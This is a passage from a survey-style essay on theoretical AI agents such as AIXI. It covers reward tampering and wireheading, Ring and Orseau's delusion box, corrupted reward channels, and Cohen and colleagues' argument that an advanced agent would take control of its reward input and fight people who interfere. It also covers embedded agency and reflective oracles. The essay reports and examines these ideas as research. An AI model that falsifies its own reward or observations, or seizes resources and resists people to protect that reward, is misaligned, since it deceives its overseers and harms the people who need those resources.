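| leaves the mess and rewires the button | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's value depends only on the last column. All three plans earn 1, so if work reduces its reward even slightly, the robot will choose the plan that takes the least work.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Reward hacking, in its broad sense, exploits a reward that correctly measures what it was built to measure but poorly reflects the designer's goal. *Wireheading* interferes with the measurement itself. An owner who looks under the bed closes the gap between intended and sent rewards, and a tamper-proof wire closes the gap between sent and received rewards, but neither remedy closes the other gap. Some cases are hard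 to classify. One robotic gripper learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The judge sent a high reward in good faith and the gripper received it unaltered, but the gripper had interfered with what the judge saw.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes reward tampering to reinforcement learning theory's assumption that the source of the reward lies outside the agent's environment. The assumption fails for a general agent whose environment contains the computer that stores its rewards. This criticism fits an MDP with a reward function that nobody can alter, but it fits Hutter's model less well, because that model already includes the source of the reward in the environment and lets it respond to the agent's actions in any way. Hutter's model can describe tampering, but it has no symbol for the reward the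 agent would have received without it.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the extreme case, where the agent has complete control over its percepts. It splits the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designer cares about, and a *delusion box* between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program d for the box. The inner environment produces a percept e, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives d(e). The initial program leaves every percept unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing there can react to it.

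Ring and Orseau put four agents in this situation. All four plan in the same way but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the rewards it receives | yes, to show a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | the chance of soon observing that it has reached a goal | yes, to show those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | the number of correct predictions of its next observation | yes, to show something predictable |
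| Knowledge-seeking | the improbability of its history | not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent needs only to be confident enough that the box exists. Let p be its probability for this, and let r̄ be its average reward per cycle without the box. Using the box is worth at least p per cycle, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and can't be below 0 otherwise. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

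p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will switch by the time p passes 2/3, while one that averages 0.9 may not switch until p is about 0.91.

The goal-seeking agent can switch to the box on much weaker evidence, because its utility halves with each cycle of delay. Suppose its goal is to see a completed jigsaw, which takes 10 cycles of work or one cycle with the box. Work is worth 2⁻¹⁰. If p is the probability that the box works, the box is worth at least p/2, so any p above 1/512 is enough for the agent to switch.

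The prediction-seeking agent makes errors while it learns, and makes more of them in a complex world than in a simple one. Once it believes the box exists, it can stop learning about the world and use the box to give itself an endless sequence of zeros, which it will always predict correctly.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from percepts it wrote itself. In the earlier lamp example, trying both buttons gave it a utility of −1/4. If it instead programs the delusion box to always show a lit lamp, it sees what it expected, rules out nothing and ends with a utility of −1.

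Ring and Orseau call these results statements supported by arguments, not theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. This agent may also not study what its designer finds interesting, because it can keep observing a source of noise outside its control forever, as in the earlier example of the die.

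The reward-seeking agent can use the box to replace its reward while leaving its observations unchanged, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which also use the box, have to overwrite their observations and can no longer see the world. Seeing the world helps an agent protect its supply of reward. Ring and Orseau argue that when the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent can come to behave exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

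According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states flatly that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward. This goes further than Ring and Orseau's result, which assumes that the agent has already explored enough to believe in a delusion box. AIXI can stop exploring before it finds one.

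### When the reward may be false

A designer might hope to fix this by building an agent that wants the intended reward and treats the received one only as evidence. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when such an agent can succeed. They add a *corruption function* C to an ordinary MDP. Each state s has a true reward, and the agent sees

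observed(s) = C(s, true(s))

A state is sound if the function C returns its true reward unchanged. C covers any cause of error. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high score but losing every race. Another is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper measures failure by regret, calculated from true reward, so an agent gains nothing by collecting false rewards.

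Suppose the robot can move freely between a hall, a kitchen and a shower, and rewards can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The true reward is 0 in the hall, 0.5 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot observes the true reward in the hall and kitchen, but it always observes 1 in the shower because the sensor there is faulty. If it maximises observed reward, it moves into the shower and gets 0.5 less true reward per step than it would in the kitchen.

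An agent that wants the true reward faces a harder problem than it seems, because many worlds produce the same readings. If any corruption is possible, these two are among them:

| | Hall | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in both worlds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True reward in world A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True reward in world B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that spends n of its t steps in the kitchen earns n in world A and t − n in world B. The best possible total is t in both worlds, so its regret is t − n in A and n in B. These add up to t, so one of them must be at least t/2. The robot can't adjust n to suit its world because it receives the same percepts in both.

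Everitt and colleagues prove this in general. If the class of possible worlds includes every true reward function and every corruption function, then for any policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

Even the cleverest policy can do at most twice as well as the worst one, by this measure. The proof pairs every world with a twin whose true rewards are 1 − true(s) and whose corruption function undoes the change, so that the readings stay the same. A policy that earns G in one world earns t − G in its twin. If the possible totals in the first world run from m to M, the totals in its twin run from t − M to t − m, and the two regrets are

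(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m

At least one of them is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the world with the largest M − m gives the theorem, since M − m is the regret of the worst policy there.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. One natural restriction is that observed and true rewards never differ by much, but their examples all violate it, since a corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and a true reward of zero. They instead assume that at most q states are corrupt.

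In the house, let q be 1. Seven sets of true rewards fit the readings: one where every sensor is sound, and two alternatives for each room whose sensor might be wrong. A robot that considers all seven equally likely expects 0.79 from the shower, 0.5 from the kitchen and 0.21 from the hall. It chooses the shower even though it aims only for true reward and takes into account that a sensor may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove a more severe version. If at least two of n suspect states can be corrupt, then in some otherwise easy worlds such an agent loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. With 100 suspect states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

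### Second opinions

The robot in the shower can't detect that its sensor is wrong because it learns about each room's reward only while standing in that room. Everitt and colleagues call states that reveal only their own reward self-observing. Their solution is *decoupled* feedback, which also tells the agent about the rewards of other states. Several existing proposals do this. An agent might watch an expert who knows the true reward, read stories that show which actions people approve of, or occasionally receive a careful human evaluation of some situation.

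In the house, the robot might now receive a report about a randomly chosen room at each step. The corruption depends on where the robot is, so every report it receives in the shower is 1.

| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary agent sees only the diagonal entries, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. With the whole table, the robot can take a majority vote in each column and get the true rewards, 0, 0.5 and 0. If it moves at random, it will have seen all nine entries after about 25 steps on average, and can then stay in the kitchen.

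A majority vote identifies a state's true reward whenever more than 2q states report on it, because at most q of the reports are wrong and the right ones all agree. Three rooms are enough for q = 1. With two rooms, conflicting reports would leave a tie, but matching reports would be right because at most one room is corrupt. A single report is also enough if it comes from a state that the designer has made safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state has either more than 2q reports or a report from a safe state, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, then the agent can learn the true rewards in finite expected time. The average regret per step of an agent whose goal is true reward then tends to 0.

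The vote assumes that errors depend on location. If the stories all share a bias, or the expert makes the same mistake everywhere, every row of the table is wrong in the same way, and so is the majority. The limit q also assumes that the agent cannot spread the corruption. If a robot can carry the short circuit from the shower into the hall, two of the three rooms will be corrupt and the vote will give the wrong answer.

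Everitt and colleagues also examine *quantilisation*, where the agent picks at random from a set of good options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 states show rewards of at least 0.9, but one of them is corrupt and has a true reward of 0. An agent that chooses the highest observed reward may well end up in the corrupt state forever. An agent that chooses at random among the 100 lands there 1% of the time and earns a true reward of at least 0.89 on average. This helps only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

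### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Everitt and colleagues fix the corruption function in advance. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask whether an advanced agent would look for ways to corrupt its own reward. Their answer starts from the idea that a reward carries information about something in the world, and that the agent has to work out what that something is.

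In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The box is always right, so the judge makes no errors. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two hypotheses explain every reward so far:

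- The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera sees.

The distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees, make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment with paper can refute the proximal hypothesis, because whatever the agent receives has come through the camera. An agent that accepts the proximal hypothesis has an incentive to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

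Cohen and colleagues reach this conclusion from six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands what information is worth.
3. It doesn't start with a large bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.
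4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, some course of action probably gives it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment, while 5 and 6 lead from its result to a struggle with people. A small calculation shows how 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, control of the camera would earn 1, and the test costs 0.6 once. If the agent gives the proximal hypothesis probability p and has n cycles left after the test, testing pays when

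p × 0.4 × n > 0.6, or n > 1.5/p

With p = 1/100, the test is worthwhile if more than 150 cycles remain. With AIXI's starting weights, if the proximal hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe than the distal one, p is about 1/1,000 and about 1,500 cycles must remain. If the difference is 30 bits, about 1.6 billion must remain.

### Objections to the assumptions

The most basic objection is to Assumption 1. Alex Turner argued in the post "Reward is not the optimization target" that a trained system needn't want reward at all. In an interview with Cohen, the host of Hear This Idea compares training to dog breeding, in which a breeder picks the dogs that perform best and the dogs never learn that they were being selected. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out in its first few attempts at each game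 what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. If it can alter that observation, the argument applies.

The reply works for agents that keep learning their goals from a signal while they act, but not for a system that acquired fixed goals in training and no longer uses any score. The objection doesn't arise for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

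Cohen himself designed an agent that doesn't plan in this way, which is a counterexample to Assumption 2. He thinks nobody is likely to build one without trying to.

Whether Assumption 3 holds depends on the task. Cohen agrees that it would fail for an agent that only plays chess. "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell, and it is hard to see how the agent could test the difference by moving pawns. The proximal hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent that already has to model cameras and computers for its work.

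A designer might be able to create the bias on purpose. One of the hosts suggests holding up paper during training and telling the agent, perhaps by pressing a button, that these rewards don't count. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is slightly longer but still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen leaves open whether many such additions could make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider. The dogmatic priors described earlier suggest that a strong enough bias could work in principle, but the designer would have to find one that protects a useful policy.

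Short horizons weaken Assumption 4. With five cycles left, the agent in the calculation above would test only if p were over 0.3. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as the argument predicts, but such an agent is no use for long projects.

The remaining objections concern what the agent does after the experiment. One is that it could keep a piece of paper in front of the lens without needing power over anyone. Cohen answers that something, such as a person or a comet, might remove the paper. If more resources raise the chance of permanent maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, an agent with no penalty for effort will use them, and people who need the same resources to grow food will lose out. The gain in this example is less than a millionth of the total, so the answer holds only if nothing offsets it. A small penalty for using energy could outweigh the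 gain, as could a small risk that seizing resources would provoke people into switching the agent off. Cohen says it's unclear how to build such a penalty into an agent, and Assumption 6 is meant to rule out the risk.

Cohen doubts that other advanced agents would guard against a takeover, because he expects them to have the same weakness. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He also doubts that weaker agents would cause smaller versions of the disaster, because they would foresee that people would switch them off. That reasoning applies only to agents with such foresight, and the racing boat circled its lagoon without any plan to avoid its designers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the argument of Cohen and colleagues as a limiting-case analysis, which seems right. The argument concerns agents that plan almost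 perfectly over very long periods, and it does little to show how capable an agent has to be before the limit becomes a good guide.

### Is the separate channel the cause?

Wyeth and Hutter cite this argument as a reason to look beyond rewards. In their view, AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever form of reward the creators chose. So it matters whether removing the reward channel also removes the problem.

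Suppose a robot looks after a plant for 100 days. Nobody sends it a reward, and its utility is the number of days on which the plant looks healthy in the camera image. If the robot waters the plant, it looks healthy 90% of the time, for an expected utility of 90. If the robot spends the first day hanging a photograph of a healthy plant in front of the lens, its utility is 99, so it hangs the photograph.

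The problem therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward channel. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no reward channel either, and both use the delusion box. The plant robot and AIXI both have goals that depend on their inputs, and both can change those inputs through their actions. Cohen and colleagues state their argument in these terms, for any agent whose observations inform it about its goal. A separate channel does let an agent falsify its reward and still observe the world, whereas the plant robot can no longer see the plant once it falsifies its observations.

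Curiosity can fail in a similar way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) compares tampering to an earlier experiment in which a curious agent could change the channel on a "noisy TV". The agent calculated its own curiosity bonus, but the TV still slowed its learning drastically, though some agents eventually reached the intended reward. The agent had found a source of bonus that it could control without falsifying anything and that had no connection to the task.

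Preventing the robot from altering its utility function wouldn't help the plant. *The Veto Variable* summarises work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna on design conditions that remove the incentive to tamper. One is *current-reward optimisation*, where the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. Such an agent gains nothing by installing a more generous function, because it would judge the change by its present function. But the plant robot applied its original function to a false image. *Satisfied, Not Solving* notes that the same line of work separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's input.

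The utility function could also depend on the robot's actions, since they are part of the history, and subtract 100 for hanging a photograph. The robot might then turn the camera towards a neighbour's plant instead. In Ring and Orseau's model, a designer could forbid all tampering at once, because the program for the delusion box is a separate part of each action. Ordinary actions have no separate part that identifies tampering, so the designer would have to anticipate every method the robot might use.

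Hibbard's model-based utility functions, described earlier, avoid the list. The robot would score each day by how probable its world model makes it that the plant is healthy. If it hangs the photograph and stops watering, the model predicts a dead plant whatever the camera shows, so this plan's utility is close to 0, compared with about 90 for watering. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard answers the objection that this requires an accurate model. He points out that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair.

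Even an accurate model doesn't ensure that the utility function refers to the right thing in it. If the designer's description of a healthy plant also fits a plastic one, the robot can replace the real plant with a plastic one, leave the camera alone and score 99 with a perfectly accurate model. The robot hasn't falsified any signal, but the reward the designer specified still differs from the intended one.

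## What is lost by treating the agent and its world as separate?

The plant robot could fool its camera, but nothing in its world could alter the program that chose its actions. The same is true of every agent in Hutter's model. Real agents, however, run on hardware that overheats, runs out of memory and breaks. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on, with the traditional picture of an agent that acts from outside, can model its environment in every detail and doesn't need to reason about itself.

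### Four assumptions about the boundary

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures the boundary as complete except for two slits. Sensory information enters the agent through one, and motor signals leave through the other. Spelled out, the model assumes that:

- only actions and percepts cross the boundary
- the agent's computation costs nothing, and nothing can damage it
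- the agent and the environment take turns
- the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

Having the agent and environment take turns is mostly a convenience. A model can represent a world that doesn't wait by using short cycles and supplying a default action whenever the agent hasn't decided in time. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a definition of this kind, Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, in which a program might run for 0.01 seconds per cycle. Under this definition, the best agent is the best program for a particular machine.

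Theorems depend on the other three assumptions. AIXI gets the highest possible score partly because a policy's own calculations don't lower its score. Orseau and Ring point out that on a real machine, AIXI would compute forever and never act.

The rule that only actions and percepts cross the boundary makes the value of a policy well defined. Two agents that behave identically have the same value in every environment, because the environment responds only to what they do. This is no longer true if the environment can read the agent's code. Orseau and Ring note that, for every agent, some environment then always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

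Learning depends on having the true environment among the hypotheses. The mixture's probability never falls below w(μ) times the true one, but this guarantees nothing if w(μ) is 0. Suppose the earlier agent, which believes the left arm wins with probability either 0.8 or 0.2, faces an arm that wins half the time. A win and a loss cancel out, so the agent's odds depend only on the difference between the number of wins and losses. After 100 pulls, a difference of about 10 is typical, which gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one. An agent that keeps pulling will become almost certain of each hypothesis in turn, over and over, though both are wrong. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem for an agent too small to store even one correct hypothesis about the world that contains it.

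### What goes wrong inside the world

Soares uses the *Heating Up game* to illustrate how thinking can itself reduce an agent's reward. A box holds ten prizes and normally gives each agent one. An agent can crack it open and take all ten, but only after a very large amount of computation. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Taking one prize earns 1, cracking the box earns 10, and overheating earns 0.

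Hutter's model can't represent this game. Suppose two agents have the same history and both enter the code that cracks the box, but one had the code stored and the other searched for it and overheated. The model has a single probability μ(e | h a) for each percept after a given history and action, so both agents must have the same chance of the reward. Adding temperature to the action wouldn't help, because the agent could then choose "cool" and do the search anyway.

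Planning can also fail when the agent knows exactly how the outside world responds to its actions. A robot has ten cycles to live and earns 0.5 for each cycle of work. It can also open a hot panel, which earns 1 once, but the heat corrupts its processor and it does nothing from then on. Nothing else in the world changes, so work would still earn 0.5. The planning recursion takes the maximum over future actions, which gives

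open the panel, then work: 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

always work: 10 × 0.5 = 5

The robot opens the panel and earns a total reward of 1. Its mistake is to take the maximum as if the same agent would still be choosing in later cycles.

One could instead represent the damage with a world that ignores the robot's later choices. AIXI's mixture contains such worlds, so AIXI won't necessarily make this mistake. But it would need evidence for one of them before opening the panel, for instance from watching other robots. Even then, it would model the damage as a change in the world, never in its own program. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its source code.

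An agent's memory can also be part of the environment, which can then alter it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, model this case and show that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 if its two actions differ, but the world wipes its memory between them. A deterministic agent does the same thing twice and earns 0, while one that tosses a coin each time earns 1/2 on average. In the ordinary model, some deterministic policy is always optimal if there are finitely many actions and percepts and the discount weights have a finite sum.

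Limiting the agent's computation creates a further difficulty. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs that take at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes more than t steps, so any program that simulates a world containing the predictor also exceeds the limit, and the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. A program within the limit may still predict the predictor's observations very well, but the usual proof of convergence no longer applies.

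Soares also asks what alternatives an embedded agent has. Hutter's environment specifies a response to every action, whether or not the agent takes it. But a deterministic agent that is part of a deterministic world takes only one action, and it isn't clear what "would have happened" if it had taken another.

### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter try to prove some of these claimed failures in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. The obvious repair is to explain both the screen and the button presses with one set of rules. Researchers had usually assumed this fails, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

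Wyeth and Hutter call the repaired agent *joint AIXI*. Its hypotheses are probability distributions over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. In cycle k, the two agents weight a hypothesis ν in proportion to

AIXI: w(ν) × ν(e₁ … eₖ₋₁ ‖ a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

joint AIXI: w(ν) × ν(a₁ e₁ … aₖ₋₁ eₖ₋₁ aₖ)

AIXI treats actions as inputs, and a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, including the one the agent is now considering.

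The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent considers a sunny universe and a rainy one equally likely. According to its hypotheses, it takes an umbrella with probability 0.1 in the sunny universe and 0.9 in the rainy one. The umbrella has no effect on the weather.

| Action | Reward if sunny | Reward if rainy | Expected by AIXI | Expected by joint AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
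| leave it at home | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

AIXI gives rain and sun even odds, so it takes the umbrella. Joint AIXI treats leaving the umbrella at home as evidence of sun, so it leaves the umbrella behind. Joint AIXI's reasoning is a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas *causal decision theory* considers only what the action causes.

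Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns a very simple environment in which the action is 0 or 1 and the reward copies it. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to 0 as the sequence grows. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so the probability it assigns to the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive number. The result adapts a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

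Their positive result uses the renormalised mixture. If the environment is deterministic and computable and never stops responding, the probability this mixture assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are. The copying environment meets these conditions, so the first failure must come from semimeasure loss. The original mixture keeps assigning probability to no symbol appearing, rather than to the wrong reward. Whether renormalisation also works for random environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

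Neither result shows that joint AIXI behaves badly. The negative result relies on an adversary choosing the actions and on an uncomputable sequence. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that converts each hypothesis into an ordinary environment before averaging, so that only percepts affect the weights. An agent using this mixture would take the umbrella, and the mixture keeps AIXI's lower bound on the probability of the true percepts, up to a constant factor.

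### Letting the world run the agent

Orseau and Ring depart much further from the original model. In the notation used so far, the standard value of a policy has one sum for the agent and one for the environment:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) × Σ μ(e | h a) × (r + V(π, h a e)), over every action a and percept e

They remove the boundary in two steps. A *space-embedded* agent proposes its own next program along with its action, and the environment returns the program that the agent will actually run. An outside machine still does the agent's calculations, in unlimited time. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment does the calculations too, and only one sum is left:

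V(p₁ … pₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(pₜ | p₁ … pₜ₋₁) × (γₜ × u(p₁ … pₜ) + V(p₁ … pₜ)), over every possible pₜ

Here pₜ is everything in the agent's memory at step t, including its program. The distribution ρ describes how the world develops, u is a utility function and γₜ is a discount weight. The only choice is the initial program p₁, which the programmers pick from all programs of at most l bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long.

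This formula handles the hot panel correctly. A program that always works is worth 5. A program written to open the panel and then work is worth only 1, because ρ gives the program that actually runs in the second cycle, which is the damaged one. The formula no longer takes a maximum over later actions, which would have ignored the damage.

Orseau and Ring's example is set in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square must dodge or block them. The agent may drift away from its original cells or merge with its surroundings. The agent's program need not contain the utility function, which is used only to compare initial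 squares.

The formula no longer has separate actions, observations or rewards, so we can no longer ask about each of them as we could in earlier sections. Orseau and Ring concede that the hidden interaction loop makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Soares objects that the definition requires a ρ that already contains our beliefs about the world, so it does little to explain how an embedded agent should learn. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. This criticism seems fair, because the equation expresses what programmers want without narrowing down which programs would provide it.

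### Agents that model one another

The assumption about hypotheses also fails when the world contains a second agent of the same kind. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so if two AIXIs meet, neither has a hypothesis that contains the other. Making them computable doesn't remove the problem, because if each predicts the other by simulating it, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes.

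Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*: finding a large class of policies that contains an agent's best policy when the agent believes the others' policies come from that class. Small classes are easy to find. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better in every round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class consists of policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and always defect after that. The best response to any belief about these policies is also in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may lie outside the class.

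Their solution uses *reflective oracles*. A program can query such an oracle about whether a program T, given input x, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. T may itself query the oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either at random.

The oracle's random answers avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever is less likely according to the answer. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were 1, the program would always output 0, and if q were 0, it would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. Only q = 1/2 is consistent. When a program may never output anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible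 outputs, so every semimeasure becomes an ordinary probability distribution.

The agent can also use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose two actions have values of 0.7 and 0.5. Leike and colleagues construct a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. It does, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which doesn't matter because either action is optimal.

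Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first showed heads 60% of the time, the second would always show tails, and the first would then do better by always showing tails too. The only stable outcome is for both to show heads half the time. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If the agents know the game and each other's policies, they reach this equilibrium through the oracle's answers to tied questions, although neither tries to be unpredictable.

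The mixture over all programs with access to the oracle is itself a program with access to the oracle, and so is an optimal policy for that mixture. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses therefore include worlds containing other agents as powerful as itself. At least one reflective oracle is also limit-computable. The construction lists all possible questions, tries rough answers to the first few, and checks them for contradictions by running the programs for a few steps. It then adds questions and precision, backtracking when it cannot continue, and the answers eventually settle.

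Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth may still fail to learn to play well, because a dogmatic prior can trap them if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3, but their priors keep both from changing their patterns. Agents that use Thompson sampling escape this trap. In any computable game, the probability that each agent's policy is within a chosen tolerance of a best response tends to 1. These agents may still respond badly to moves that nobody makes. Leike and Hutter note a similar limit in AIXI, which generally learns the value only of what it does.

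In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, correct part of this history. They state that the 2016 version did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply that proof and extend the oracles to more than two actions.

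Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. The agent's hypotheses cover its own actions, so it has no reason to treat them as an adversary's. But they also see a serious limitation, since the agent still has unlimited computation and it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. Reflective AIXI therefore addresses self-reference much better than it addresses the thermometer in the Heating Up game.

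### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes both the agent's policy and its environment. They give simpler universes more weight and predict their own actions along with their percepts. The oracles allow the true universe to be among the hypotheses, so the agents' predictions of one another can be consistent.

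The simplicity weighting makes these agents expect others to resemble them. Suppose describing one agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Two unrelated agents of this size take about 2,000 bits, but two copies might take only 1,020, since the second needs little more than an instruction to repeat the first. Other things being equal, the universe with copies then starts with 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the universe with unrelated agents. The paper proves more generally that, under this weighting, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

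This resemblance affects what the agents do in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, where an agent plays against a copy of itself. Let mutual cooperation earn 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent, with probability q of cooperation, compares

cooperate: 3q

defect: 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1

and always defects. An embedded agent that expects its copy to make the same choice with probability m compares

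cooperate: 3m

defect: m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 3m

and cooperates if m is above 2/3. If both reason this way, each earns 3 instead of 1.

The same arithmetic gave a much less attractive answer in the umbrella example. The paper's defence is that similar agents really are linked, because they have a common origin or have arrived at similar solutions. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still object that an agent's choice doesn't change what its copy does. The mathematics shows how to follow the evidence consistently, but it doesn't establish whether a link without causation is a reason to act.

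The paper proves that its agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to that agent's beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to others. In the full *embedded equilibrium*, the beliefs about similarity must be true. The proof covers only the subjective version, so agents could settle on cooperation or defection because they are wrong about what would follow from the other choice.

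### Finding the boundary again

All of these agents can compute without limit. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents with limited computation. They start with a world, such as the Game of Life, that can carry out any computation and changes by the same local rule everywhere. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of this world, with some cells for its input, some for its output and some for its internal state.

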